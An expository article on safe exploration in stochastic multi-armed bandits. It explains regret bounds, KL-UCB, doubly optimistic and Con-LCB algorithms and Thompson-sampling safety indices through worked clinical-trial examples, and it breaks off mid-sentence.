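# Safe exploration in stochastic bandits: optimistic index strategies under safety constraints

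## Stochastic bandits and what a safety limit adds

A stochastic bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options of unknown quality and learns only about the option it tries. The options are called arms, and choosing an arm is called playing it. The terms come from "one-armed bandit", an old slang name for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler facing a machine with several levers whose odds are unknown. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) traces the problem to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and each play treats one patient, and credits Robbins with stating it formally in 1952. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements and recommendations.

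A treatment can be harmful as well as useless. Safe exploration extends the ordinary bandit problem, in which only reward counts, to cases where arms can also be unsafe. The learner has to find the best arm among those that are safe enough, without knowing in advance which ones they are and without trying the others too often.

### The cost of finding out

The ordinary problem has K arms. Each play of an arm yields a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's fixed distribution. An arm with mean reward μ has reward gap Δ = μ* − μ, where μ* is the highest mean of any arm. Regret is the reward that the learner loses, on average, by not playing the best arm from the start. Over T plays, it equals the sum, over all arms, of the arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner plays it. Analyzing regret therefore reduces to counting plays of inferior arms.

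A learner cannot avoid all of those plays, because one that never experiments can get stuck. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. The learner has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third five times, with two successes. If it always chose the arm with the highest average, it would play the 60% arm forever. But five trials are too few to judge the third arm, and there is a real chance that it is the best. Experimenting at random, however, keeps wasting plays on the 40% arm, which a thousand trials have already ruled out.

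How much experimenting is enough? Lai and Robbins answered this in 1985. Their bound uses the KL divergence, which measures how easily data from a yes/no variable with mean a can be told from data with mean b:

d(a‖b) = a·log(a/b) + (1−a)·log((1−a)/(1−b)), with natural logarithms.

For yes/no rewards, any strategy that performs reasonably on every problem must play each inferior arm at least about

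log T / d(μ‖μ*)

times when T is large. In words: the harder an arm is to tell from one as good as the best, the more often the learner has to play it, and the requirement never quite stops growing. Take arms with means 0.5 and 0.3. Here d(0.3‖0.5) is about 0.082, so the weaker arm needs roughly 112 plays out of the first 10,000 and 168 out of the first million. A hundredfold longer run costs only half as many plays again.

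*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a short proof. It compares the real world with a second one, identical except that the weaker arm's mean reward is μ′, slightly above 0.5, which makes it the best arm. Only plays of that arm help the learner tell the two worlds apart, and each provides d(0.3‖μ′) of information. A good strategy must play the arm on a vanishing fraction of rounds in the real world and on nearly all rounds in the second. The divergence between those two fractions grows like log T, and the information collected must be at least as large. Dividing by d(0.3‖μ′) and letting μ′ fall towards 0.5 gives the bound.

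A strategy "performs reasonably on every problem" if, whatever the means, the number of times it plays each inferior arm grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Without this condition the bound would be false, because always playing the first arm gives zero regret on problems where that arm is best.

Logarithmic regret is therefore the best possible long-run rate on a fixed problem with finitely many arms. Garivier and colleagues show that regret at first grows almost in proportion to T, while the learner cannot yet tell the arms apart. With two yes/no arms of means 0.50 and 0.49, their result implies that any strategy at least as good as choosing at random uses the worse arm for at least a quarter of its first 625 plays. They add that applications may never reach the logarithmic phase, especially when there are many arms. There is also a worst-case bound: for every strategy and every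 T, some problem with K arms forces a regret of at least √(KT)/20, because an adversary who knows T can choose gaps too small to detect in that time. Papers on safe bandits report both kinds of rate, often using the logarithmic one for long-run regret on a fixed problem and the square-root one for the worst case at a given T.

### Optimism as a rule for choosing

An arm's upper confidence bound is the highest mean reward that is still plausible given that arm's own results. The learner computes this bound for each arm and plays the arm with the highest one. A score computed separately for each arm in this way is called an index. Garivier and Cappé (2011) explain in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* that the approach is called optimistic because the learner acts as if every arm were as good as the data allow. An arm can have a high index because its rewards are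 high or because the learner knows little about it, so the learner has a reason to experiment with unfamiliar arms as well as to play those that do well.

The KL-UCB index of Garivier and Cappé uses the divergence from the Lai–Robbins bound to decide what counts as plausible. If an arm has an average reward of m after N plays, its index at round t is the largest q between 0 and 1 for which

N·d(m‖q) ≤ log t + 3·log log t.

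The log log term is there for the proof, and Garivier and Cappé recommend dropping it in practice. Suppose the learner drops it and, after 100 rounds, has played a weak arm 10 times, with an average of 0.3, and a better arm 90 times, with an average of 0.5. The indices are 0.76 and 0.66, so the learner plays the weak arm next. After 1,000 rounds, with 100 and 900 plays and the same averages, the indices are 0.48 and 0.56, so the learner plays the better arm. It will still play the weak arm occasionally, because the index of any arm that goes unplayed rises slowly with log t.

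The logarithm arises because KL-UCB stops choosing the weak arm when N·d(0.3‖0.5) exceeds log t, which happens after about log t / d(0.3‖0.5) plays. The lower bound contains the same number, and Garivier and Cappé prove that KL-UCB matches the bound for yes/no rewards, including the constant. The older UCB index adds a margin proportional to √(log t / N) to the average, which amounts to replacing d(a‖b) with 2(a−b)². The two expressions are almost equal near 0.5 but differ near 0 and 1. For means of 0.90 and 0.99, the divergence is about nine times larger, so KL-UCB can drop the inferior arm after far fewer plays.

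These statements all describe averages over many runs. Garivier and Cappé note that regret is of order log T in most runs. In a few, early bad luck makes the best arm look poor, so the learner rarely plays it and has little chance to correct the mistake, and regret grows in proportion to T.

Thompson sampling explores through randomness instead. In each round, the learner draws a mean for every arm from its current beliefs about that arm and plays the arm with the highest draw. In the three-arm example of Russo and colleagues, it would play the little-tried arm with probability 0.18, which is the probability, given the data, that this arm is the best.

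### Adding a limit on harm

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) adds an unknown safety risk ν to each arm. Each play yields a reward and a noisy reading of harm between 0 and 1, and ν is the mean of the arm's harm readings. The learner knows a risk limit α, and an arm is safe if ν ≤ α. The best safe arm is the safe arm with the highest mean reward, and from here on μ* is its mean reward. This definition requires at least one safe arm, but Chen and colleagues point out that one can always add an arm with no reward and no risk, such as a placebo.

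Two gaps then describe how bad an arm is. The reward gap Δ is how far its mean reward falls short of μ*, or zero if it does not. The safety gap Γ is how far its risk exceeds α, or zero if it does not. Safe-bandit regret adds up, over all plays, the larger of the two gaps of the arm played:

R(T) = Σ max(Δ, Γ).

If there is a single best safe arm, it is the only arm with both gaps at zero, so every play of another arm adds to the regret. Chen and colleagues also track the number of unsafe plays, a cruder measure that ignores how far an arm exceeds the safety limit.

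An example with three arms shows most of what is unusual about this problem. The arms are three treatments, each of which either works or doesn't and either causes a side effect or doesn't, and the safety limit is α = 0.5.

| Arm | Mean reward μ | Safety risk ν | Reward gap Δ | Safety gap Γ | Regret per play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
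| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

A is the best safe arm. B works better but is unsafe, and C is well within the safety limit but works poorly. A hundred plays of C add 20 to regret, while a hundred plays of B add only 10, even though B breaks the limit. Anyone who thinks B should rank as worse has a reason to count unsafe plays separately, which gives zero for C and 100 for B. The two measures are still linked, because each unsafe play of B adds 0.1 to regret. If B is the only unsafe arm, the number of unsafe plays is therefore at most ten times the regret. If B's risk were 0.501 instead of 0.6, the factor would be a thousand, and the bound would be too loose to be of much use.

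Under a safety limit, the learner finds out whether an arm is safe only by playing it, and playing it can cause harm. A failed experiment in an ordinary bandit wastes a round, but here some patients have to take B before the learner can rule it out on the evidence. A few patients aren't enough. Among 20 patients on B, the observed rate of side effects is at or below the limit of 0.5 about one time in four. The learner can't infer safety from rewards either, because nothing in the set-up ties an arm's mean reward to its risk.

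A high reward also no longer justifies playing an unsafe arm. KL-UCB run on the rewards alone would identify B as the highest-reward arm and play it on all but a logarithmic number of rounds, so safe-bandit regret would grow by 0.1 on nearly every round. B's reward advantage of 0.2 over A does not reduce this regret. Chen and colleagues chose the larger of the two gaps because they have clinical trials in mind, where extra benefit does not make up for exposing a patient to undue risk.

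The least obvious change is that more data may not make it easier to tell whether the best safe arm is safe, because its risk may lie exactly on the limit, as A's does. Rewards get easier to compare with data because they differ. The more the learner plays A and C, the clearer it becomes that 0.5 beats 0.3. But A's risk equals the limit, so its observed harm rate exceeds 0.5 with probability 46% after 100 plays and 49.6% after 10,000. A learner that plays only arms whose observed rate is within the limit would therefore keep rejecting A about half the time, however long it ran. With three arms an exact tie is a coincidence, but we should expect near-ties wherever reward and risk rise together. If a higher dose of a drug both works better and does more harm, the best permitted dose is the one closest to the limit.

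### Why a penalty weight does not do the job

It would be convenient to avoid all this by folding harm into the reward. Choose a weight w, give each arm the score μ − w·ν, and hand the score to any ordinary bandit algorithm. On the three arms above this fails for every w. The scores are

A: 0.5 − 0.5w, B: 0.7 − 0.6w, C: 0.3 − 0.2w.

B beats A whenever w is below 2, and C beats A whenever w is above 2/3. Every possible weight falls in at least one of these ranges, so A never comes first, and at w = 1.5 it comes last. The algorithm settles on B if w is below 1 and on C if w is above 1. Regret then grows in proportion to T, at 0.1 per play with B and 0.2 per play with C.

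On a plot of reward against risk, the straight line from C to B has a reward of 0.6 at a risk of 0.5, so A, with a reward of 0.5, lies below it. A weighted sum can only select points on the upper edge of the plot, which have no such line above them, so it never selects A. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same point about training neural networks, using the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level ε less than 1. Any penalty weight below 1 yields x = π/2, which violates the limit, and any weight above 1 yields x = 0, which is needlessly cautious. The correct solution lies between these two values, and no penalty weight yields it.

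This does not happen with every set of arms. If A had a mean reward of 0.65, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 0.5 and about 1.17 would put it first. But choosing a weight in that range requires knowing the means, which the learner is still estimating. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, hitting a target level by adjusting the weight took seven complete training runs. A bandit learner would have to make such adjustments during play, possibly while playing B.

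A better penalty would apply only to the excess over the limit. With the score μ − w·Γ, arm A ranks first for any w above 2. But Γ depends on the arm's true mean risk, and the learner sees only individual outcomes. A patient either has the side effect or does not, so the excess of each outcome over 0.5 is either 0.5 or 0, and its average is half the arm's risk. Penalizing the excess on each play is therefore the same as using the earlier fixed-weight penalty with half the weight. To apply the limit to the mean, the learner has to estimate each arm's risk separately and compare it with α.

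Even a perfectly chosen weight can fail to determine which arm to choose. At w = 1, arms B and C have the same score. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows the same defect in a wider class of problems, in which actions also change the situation the learner faces next. When the best permitted behaviour has to involve randomising, the ideal weight gives the same top score to infinitely many behaviours, some of which break the limit. The post presents this as a difficulty for one reading of Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, namely that a single reward function can express any goal.

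The learner therefore has to keep reward and risk separate, and it needs a rule for arms whose safety is uncertain. Chen and colleagues hold that it should play any arm not yet shown to be unsafe. If it has never tried B, it may play B until the harm readings show that B is unsafe. A stricter approach permits only what the learner already knows to be safe. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, note in their overview of the field that this approach requires a safe way of playing to be known at the outset, and that it can then keep violations at zero. The third approach limits average harm, so the learner may keep playing B even after establishing that its risk is 0.6, provided it plays C often enough to bring the average back to 0.5.

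## Playing any arm not yet shown to be unsafe

A learner can discover an arm's risk only by playing it, so a learner that starts without a known safe arm can't rule out unsafe plays. Chen and colleagues accept this and try to make unsafe plays few and informative. They argue that in a clinical trial, it is worth risking somewhat more nausea than the limit allows in a few patients, in the hope of finding a drug that works for the whole population.

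These strategies are doubly optimistic because the learner judges each arm by the highest mean reward and the lowest safety risk that its results still allow. Optimism about risk, like optimism about reward, is useful because acting on a mistaken estimate produces the data that correct it. If the learner wrongly judges treatment B safe, it gives B to more patients, and their side effects reveal the mistake. But if it wrongly judges treatment A unsafe, it stops using A, collects no more data on it and may never discover the mistake.

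Chen (2024), in *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, a dissertation that extends the same work, adds that most strategies aiming for zero violations need to start from a sizeable region of actions known to be safe, which in practice often nobody can supply. The upper bound on their lost reward also grows like √T divided by the size of that region. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022), which applies double optimism to continuous actions, gives similar reasons for preferring soft enforcement to hard. Hard enforcement means that, with high probability, no violation ever occurs, while soft enforcement only requires total violations to grow more slowly than T.

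So some patients will get B. Whether that is acceptable depends on which harm is being measured. The argument about nausea doesn't apply to a fatal side effect, and the algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The algorithm, round by round

In the basic strategy of Chen and colleagues, the learner first plays every arm once. In each later round t it does the following:

1. It computes a lower bound L on the risk of every arm.
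2. It permits the arms with L ≤ α. These form the permissible set.
3. It computes an upper bound U on the mean reward of each permitted arm.
4. It plays the permitted arm with the highest U and records the reward and the harm reading.

Both bounds use the KL-UCB rule for what counts as plausible. Take an arm with N plays so far, an average reward of m and an average harm of h, and let γ = log t + 3·log log t. Then

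U = the largest q ≥ m for which N·d(m‖q) ≤ γ,

L = the smallest q ≤ h for which N·d(h‖q) ≤ γ.

U is the ordinary KL-UCB index, and L is its mirror image. If we count harmless outcomes as successes and compute U for them, we get 1 − L.

In the earlier example with three treatments, the risk limit is 0.5. A has a reward of 0.5 and a risk of 0.5, B has 0.7 and 0.6, and C has 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose their records after 500 rounds look like this:

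| Arm | Plays | Average reward | Average harm | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| B | 400 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| C | 40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

All three values of L are below 0.5, so the learner permits all three arms and plays B, which has the highest U. Of the 400 patients on B, 240 have had the side effect, but by the standard that γ sets, a true rate of 0.48 could still have produced that record. If B's average harm stays at 0.6, its L passes 0.5 once B has been played about 600 times, around round 700, and the learner stops permitting it. The learner then chooses A over C. A's average harm of 0.55 is also above the limit, but 60 patients are too few to rule A out.

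The learner filters on risk before it compares rewards, so a high reward cannot bring back an arm that the harm readings have excluded. B still returns occasionally because γ grows with t, which lowers B's L while the learner is not playing B. Once L falls below 0.5, the learner tries B again. By round 50,000, it takes about 890 plays to keep B out, compared with 600 at round 700.

About two thirds of the unsafe plays therefore fall in the first 700 rounds, so in a trial the earliest patients bear most of the risk. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* raises but does not answer the question of whether a learner could start out doubly optimistic, learn quickly but less safely, and then make up for it with a long period of cautious play.

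### Why unsafe plays stay logarithmic

As in the ordinary problem, bounding regret comes down to counting the plays of each arm.

Start with an unsafe arm such as B. The learner plays it only when L ≤ 0.5, which means that either B's average harm h is at most 0.5 or N·d(h‖0.5) ≤ γ. Pick a level y between the limit and B's true risk, say 0.57. The divergence d(h‖0.5) grows as h rises above 0.5, so once N exceeds γ/d(0.57‖0.5), with γ at its final value for round T, both conditions require h to be below 0.57. From then on, the learner plays B again only if an arm with a true risk of 0.6 shows an average harm below 0.57. By Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray, the probability of this after s plays is at most exp(−s·d(0.57‖0.6)). These probabilities shrink geometrically, so they add up to a constant that does not depend on T. For any y between α and ν, the result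 is

expected plays ≤ (log T + 3·log log T) / d(y‖α) + 2 / min(1, d(y‖ν)).

Moving y closer to ν lowers the first term towards log T / d(ν‖α) but raises the second. This step doesn't depend on rewards or on the other arms, so the same bound applies however well B works.

The next step concerns the best safe arm, here A. What keeps the learner away from C is the comparison with A, and that comparison takes place only while A is in the permissible set. Chen and colleagues describe this as the main difference from the standard proof. It looks like a serious problem, because A's risk lies exactly on the limit and its average harm is above 0.5 about half the time. But the learner excludes A only if L is above 0.5, and for that, h has to exceed 0.5 by enough to make N·d(h‖0.5) larger than γ. An inequality from Garivier and Cappé's work on KL-UCB puts the probability of this in round t at no more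 than

e·(γ·log t + 1)·exp(−γ), with e ≈ 2.718.

Since exp(−γ) equals 1/(t·log³ t), the probability is roughly e/(t·log t) when t is large. Its sum over all rounds is at most e·log log T + 4e, which is about 17 for T = 50,000. On average, then, the learner wrongly excludes A in at most about 17 rounds.

This step requires the 3·log log t term in γ. With log t alone, the same calculation would give a sum of order log³ T, which grows faster than the logarithmic terms. If A's risk were below the limit instead of at it, wrong exclusions would be even rarer.

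The remaining arms are safe but have poor rewards, such as C. In a round when A is permitted, the learner plays C only if C's U is at least as high as A's. This requires either that A's U is below A's true mean reward of 0.5 or that C's U is at least 0.5. By the same inequality as before, the first is about as rare as a wrong exclusion of A. The second stops happening, apart from runs of luck, after about log T / d(0.3‖0.5) plays of C, by the argument used for B with reward in place of risk. In general, a poor arm gets about log T / d(μ‖μ*) plays plus terms of order log log T.

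Some arms are both unsafe and low in reward. Suppose a fourth treatment, D, works as poorly as C and is as risky as B. The learner gives up D once it has enough evidence from either the rewards or the harm readings, so the smaller of the two limits on plays applies. Over 50,000 rounds, the limit from the harm readings alone would be about 537 plays, but the rewards lower it to about 131.

The proof handles reward and harm separately, so it holds however the two are related, for instance if a drug works only in the patients who suffer its side effect. It doesn't use any such relation, and Chen and colleagues list doing so as an opportunity for improvement. The proof also covers any rewards and harm readings between 0 and 1, not just yes/no outcomes, because yes/no outcomes are the most spread out for a given mean.

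### What the guarantees come to

Together these counts give the paper's Theorem 1. For every T and every ε > 0, the expected regret is at most

Σ [ (1+ε) · max(Δ, Γ) · log T / max( d(μ‖μ*), d(ν‖α) ) + ξ ].

The sum runs over all arms except the best safe one. A divergence counts only if the arm falls short on that measure, so d(μ‖μ*) is zero when μ ≥ μ*, and d(ν‖α) when ν ≤ α. The remainder ξ is of order log log T + 1/ε², with constants that get large when the gaps are small. For the expected number of unsafe plays, the theorem gives the same formula without the factor max(Δ, Γ) and with the sum restricted to unsafe arms. Both quantities therefore grow like log T, and a lower bound in the same paper shows that no strategy that does reasonably well on every problem can improve on this rate.

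In the example with A, B and C, take T = 50,000, so that log T is 10.82. Keeping only the leading terms gives

B: 10.82 / d(0.6‖0.5) = 10.82 / 0.0201 ≈ 537 plays,

C: 10.82 / d(0.3‖0.5) = 10.82 / 0.0823 ≈ 131 plays.

The other 49,300 or so plays go to A. Regret is 0.1 × 537 + 0.2 × 131, or about 80, compared with almost 5,000 for a learner that used only rewards. Of the 537 patients on B, about 322 have the side effect, 54 more than if they had all taken A.

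At this T, the leading terms alone understate the number of unsafe plays. The term 3·log log T equals 7.1, which is large compared with log T at 10.8, and including it raises the count for B to about 890. The proof also allows for bad luck, so it guarantees only that the learner plays B at most about 2,900 times on average and C at most about 730 times. The real number is probably much closer to the low end. In a simulation with the same number of rounds, the same limit and an equally risky unsafe arm, Chen and colleagues counted about 550 unsafe plays.

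The logarithmic guarantee becomes empty when a gap is tiny. If B's risk were 0.51, the leading term would be about 54,000 plays, more than there are rounds. But each of those plays would add only 0.01 to regret, or 500 over the whole run. Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues uses this to bound the expected regret whatever the gaps:

E[R(T)] ≤ √(28·K·T·log T) + 6K·log log T + 32.

The proof splits the arms at a threshold M. Arms whose larger gap is below M contribute at most M·T in total. Each remaining arm is played at most about 2·log T / gap² times, which follows from the earlier counts by setting y halfway between ν and α and using d(a‖b) ≥ 2(a−b)². Each such arm therefore contributes at most about 2·log T / M. Choosing M of order √(K·log T / T) balances the two parts.

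This bound is within a factor of order √(log T), in its dependence on K and T, of the worst-case lower bound for ordinary bandits, the special case in which every arm is safe. But its constants are large. With three arms and 50,000 rounds, the bound is about 6,800, while always playing B would give a regret of only 5,000. In this example, the bound drops below the regret of always playing B only at around 100,000 rounds. The algorithm has no comparable guarantee for the number of unsafe plays, because an arm can exceed the limit by so little that the learner plays it in almost every round.

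### Where the idea came from

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues call their approach "natural but surprisingly unstudied". The exact combination was unstudied, but double optimism is older. They acknowledge that Agrawal and Devanur paired upper bounds on reward with lower bounds on risk in 2014. But Agrawal and Devanur limited only the total harm over a run, and their learner chooses a mixture of arms. In 2020 Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta used optimistic estimates of both reward and cost in problems where actions also change the situation the learner faces next.

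Chen and colleagues do not cite their closest predecessor, *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2020), which appeared two years earlier. It studies how to choose the option with the lowest average loss among those that are not too risky. The first version was aimed mainly at finance and measured risk by the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. An appendix gave a general algorithm, Con-LCB (constrained lower confidence bound), for any quantities that the learner can estimate reliably from data. Later versions made this algorithm the main result.

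Con-LCB follows the same plan as the 2022 algorithm. The learner plays each arm once, keeps a set of "plausibly feasible" arms whose lower bound on risk is within the limit, and plays the arm in that set with the most favourable plausible value of the objective. Kagrecha and colleagues minimise a cost, whereas Chen and colleagues maximise a reward, so Con-LCB uses a lower confidence bound for the objective as well as for risk, which explains its name.

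The main difference in the algorithm is the width of the bounds. For readings between 0 and 1, Con-LCB can use the average plus or minus √(log(2T²) / (2N)). With that choice, the theorem of Kagrecha and colleagues limits the expected number of plays as follows:

| Kind of arm | Example | Expected plays at most | At T = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, reward at least μ* | B | 2·log(2T²)/Γ² + 2 | 4,470 |
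| Safe, reward below μ* | C | 2·log(2T²)/Δ² + 5 | 1,120 |
| Unsafe, reward below μ* | D | the smaller of the two leading terms, + 5 | 1,120 |

They call arms like B "deceivers" because such arms look best to anyone who ignores risk. The proof is shorter than the one from 2022. It assumes that the relevant averages stay within their margins for the whole run, counts how many plays an arm then needs to drop out, and adds a few plays for the small chance, of order 1/T, that the assumption fails.

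Con-LCB already had logarithmic bounds on unsafe plays and the rule that the faster evidence decides. Chen and colleagues improved the constant, so when T is very large, their guarantee allows about one eighth as many plays of B. The improvement comes partly from a tighter proof and narrower margins, and partly from replacing squared distances with the KL divergence.

The divergence matters most when the limit is close to zero, as limits on serious harm tend to be. Suppose the limit on a dangerous side effect is 1% and one treatment causes it in 5% of patients. At T = 50,000, log T / d(0.05‖0.01) is about 260 plays. Replacing the divergence with 2Γ² raises this to about 3,400. Kagrecha and colleagues point out that other confidence bounds fit into their algorithm with trivial changes, so this isn't a difference of principle.

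The two papers also differ in smaller ways. Con-LCB needs T in advance because its margins depend on T, whereas the 2022 algorithm can run for any length of time. Kagrecha and colleagues penalize each play of an unsafe arm only by its excess risk, which is 0.1 for D. Chen and colleagues use the larger of the excess risk and the lost reward, which for D is the lost reward of 0.2.

Kagrecha and colleagues also compared Con-LCB with a learner that uses a fixed penalty weight, on seven arms with a limit on each arm's variance. Only weights between 10/7 and 5 rank the right arm first. With smaller weights a deceiver ranks first, and with larger weights a safe but suboptimal arm does.

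### When no arm is safe

Chen and colleagues assume that a safe arm exists, so their algorithm does not cover the case where no arm is permissible. When every arm's lower bound on risk is above the limit, Con-LCB plays the arm with the lowest bound, which in effect raises the limit just enough to permit that arm. With the same margins as before, every arm except the least risky one gets at most 2·log(2T²)/g² + K + 2 plays on average, where g is the arm's risk minus the lowest risk of any arm.

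Suppose the limit in the example were 0.1, which makes A, B and C all unsafe. Over a run of 50,000 rounds, the learner eliminates them roughly in order of reward. Barring bad luck, it eliminates B after at most about 180 plays, A after at most about 280 and C after at most about 4,500. Once all three are eliminated, it mostly plays C, the least risky of them.

This fallback makes sense when a choice is unavoidable, as for an investor who must hold some portfolio or a radio that must transmit on some channel. It is harder to defend in a clinical trial. If every treatment breaks the limit, the right response may be to stop the trial, but the fallback gives the remaining patients a treatment that the evidence has already shown to be unsafe. Adding a placebo avoids this, because the learner then settles on the placebo.

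After the last round, Con-LCB also reports whether a safe arm seems to exist by setting a flag to "true" if the permissible set still contains an arm and to "false" if it is empty. If there is a safe arm, the flag is wrong with probability at most 1/T. If there is none, it is wrong with probability at most K/T, provided that T is large enough for every arm to have dropped out of the set, which takes about 3,800 rounds in the example with a limit of 0.1. The flag was right in all 1,000 runs of a test by Kagrecha and colleagues with four arms. Two of those arms were safe, so the test did not check whether the flag is right when no arm is safe.

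An error probability of 1/T falls slowly. If the learner divided its plays evenly among the arms, the probability would fall exponentially, as long as no arm's risk lay exactly on the limit. Kagrecha and colleagues prove that a learner with low regret can't achieve this on every problem. Suppose arm 1 is the only safe arm in one problem, and a second problem is identical except that arm 1 is also unsafe and riskier than some other arm. Only plays of arm 1 help the learner tell the two problems apart. But in the second problem the learner should avoid arm 1, so a learner with low regret plays it only n times on average, where n grows more slowly than any power of T. The error probabilities in the two problems then add up to at least ½·exp(−c·n), where the constant c measures how much each play of arm 1 helps distinguish them. If n is of order log T, this lower bound shrinks only like a power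 of T.

The method extends to several limits, for example one on recovery time and one on the severity of side effects. The learner permits an arm only if its lower bound on each kind of risk is within the corresponding limit. It rules out an arm that breaks several limits as soon as it has enough evidence that the arm breaks any one of them. The constants added to the play counts, and the bound on the chance of wrongly reporting that no arm is safe, grow only in proportion to the number of limits. If no arm appears to meet all the limits, the learner sets them aside one at a time, starting with the one its users ranked least important, until at least one arm qualifies. Among the arms that qualify, it plays the one with the lowest plausible risk on the last limit it set aside.

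## Bayesian versions: Thompson sampling with a safety index

Chen and colleagues also adapt Thompson sampling, which chooses arms using random scores drawn from the learner's beliefs, to safe bandits in two ways. The first version draws random scores for reward but keeps the lower confidence bound for safety. The second also bases the safety index on the learner's beliefs, but uses a low quantile of them because random draws fail when the best safe arm lies on the safety limit.

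### Random scores for reward

For yes/no outcomes, a Beta distribution describes the learner's beliefs about an arm's mean. The learner starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second, so R successes in N plays give

Beta(R + 1, N − R + 1).

This updated distribution is the posterior. If a treatment works for 3 of its first 10 patients, the posterior is Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.13. After 30 successes in 100 patients, it is Beta(31, 71), with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.045. Scores for a rarely tried arm therefore vary widely and sometimes exceed those of a better arm, which leads the learner to explore.

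In the first version, the learner permits every arm with L ≤ α, as before, then draws a reward score for each and plays the arm with the highest score. After 500 rounds in the earlier example, A had worked for 30 of 60 patients, B for 280 of 400 and C for 12 of 40. All three arms are still permitted at that point, and B gets the highest score in nearly every round. Once the learner excludes B because of its harm readings, C outscores A in about 2% of rounds at first, and less often as data accumulate.

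The regret bound has the same leading terms as that of the confidence-bound strategy. Only the remainder ξ changes, to order log log T + log(1/ε)/ε². The worst-case bound is again of order √(K·T·log T).

The safety index is the same, so unsafe arms drop out for the reason already given. Bounding the plays of C takes a new argument, which Chen and colleagues adapt from a proof by Agrawal and Goyal. Let v be a level slightly below A's mean reward of 0.5, and let p be the probability, given the data so far, that A's score exceeds v. When A is permitted and every other score is below v, the learner plays A with probability at least p, so in these rounds it plays C at most (1−p)/p times for each play of A. As plays of A accumulate, p approaches 1 so fast that these ratios add up to a constant. In the remaining rounds, the learner plays C only if C's score exceeds v, which becomes rare after about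 log T / d(0.3‖0.5) plays of C.

Beta posteriors require yes/no outcomes, so the learner records a reading of 0.7, for example, as a success with probability 0.7 and as a failure otherwise. This preserves the mean but adds noise, which is wasteful if an arm's readings hardly vary.

### Why a random safety score fails

Chen and colleagues point out that treating harm in the same way leads to linear regret when the best safe arm has a risk of exactly α. In this approach, the learner draws a risk score for each arm from Beta(S + 1, N − S + 1), where S is the number of the arm's N plays that caused harm, and permits the arm if the score is at most α.

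A learner that goes by observed harm rates has the same problem. The learner compares reward scores with each other, but A's risk score has to fall below a fixed limit that equals A's true risk. Averaged over many runs, A's risk score is therefore above the limit in roughly half of all rounds, however much data the learner has.

The share in a single run depends on luck. After 500 rounds in the example, 33 of A's 60 patients have had the side effect. A random score based on that record would reject A 78% of the time. The confidence bound for the same record is 0.26, so the original strategy permits A.

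When the learner rejects A and already knows that B is unsafe, it plays C, which adds 0.2 to its regret each round. If this happens in half of 50,000 rounds, regret is about 5,000, as much as for a learner that ignores safety and always plays B. Here the loss comes from giving patients a needlessly weak treatment.

Chen and colleagues simulated the failure with three arms whose rewards and risks were both 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They raised the risk limit α from 0.5 to 0.68 in steps of 0.02 and averaged 200 runs of 10,000 rounds at each setting. With α at 0.5, regret grew linearly. As α moved away from the middle arm's risk, growth slowed, and total regret fell roughly with the inverse square of the distance. Raising α also shrinks the third arm's safety gap, which by itself should increase regret, so the improvement comes from the middle arm's distance to the limit.

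The inverse square follows from the variance of the middle arm's risk score, which is of order 1/t after about t plays. If the arm's risk is m below the limit, the chance of a score above the limit is at most of order 1/(t·m²). Summing over rounds gives at most about log T / m² wrong rejections. Random safety scores can therefore work well if the best safe arm is far from the limit, but the learner doesn't know that distance in advance.

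One possible repair is to permit an arm if its score is at most α plus some slack. Chen and colleagues tried a slack of

C · (standard deviation of the risk posterior) · √(log t),

where C is a constant, not the treatment, and took values from 1/8 to 8, doubling each time. They kept α at 0.5 and again averaged 200 runs. They report large, linear regret for every C of 1/2 or more. No slack at all also gives linear regret, so only a narrow range of small values seemed to help.

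They call this result very preliminary, and there is reason to doubt where the useful range lies. A's score differs from its true risk because of two errors of similar size, one in the observed average and one in the draw. The chance of rejecting A at round t should therefore be about t^(−C²/4). For C = 1/8, this chance is almost constant, so regret should stay nearly linear, while for C = 2 it is about 1/t, which gives only about log T expected rejections over T rounds. Larger values of C should mainly delay the elimination of unsafe arms. To work, the slack has to shrink at the right rate as data arrive, so choosing it amounts to designing a confidence bound.

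### A low quantile as the safety index

The second version of Chen and colleagues borrows from BayesUCB, which Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier (2012), in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems*, introduced for ordinary bandits. BayesUCB plays the arm with the highest upper quantile of its reward posterior. For safety, Chen and colleagues use a quantile at the other end:

L = the δ-quantile of Beta(S, N − S + 1), or 0 if S = 0.

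The learner believes that the arm's risk is below this value with probability δ. Using S instead of S + 1 lowers the index slightly and simplifies the proof. The learner permits the arms with L ≤ α and chooses among them by random reward scores, as in the first version. Since δ is small and falls over time, L stays well below A's observed harm rate, so the learner rarely excludes A by mistake.

The quantile is also easy to interpret as a significance test. By a standard identity linking Beta and binomial distributions, L ≤ α holds exactly when

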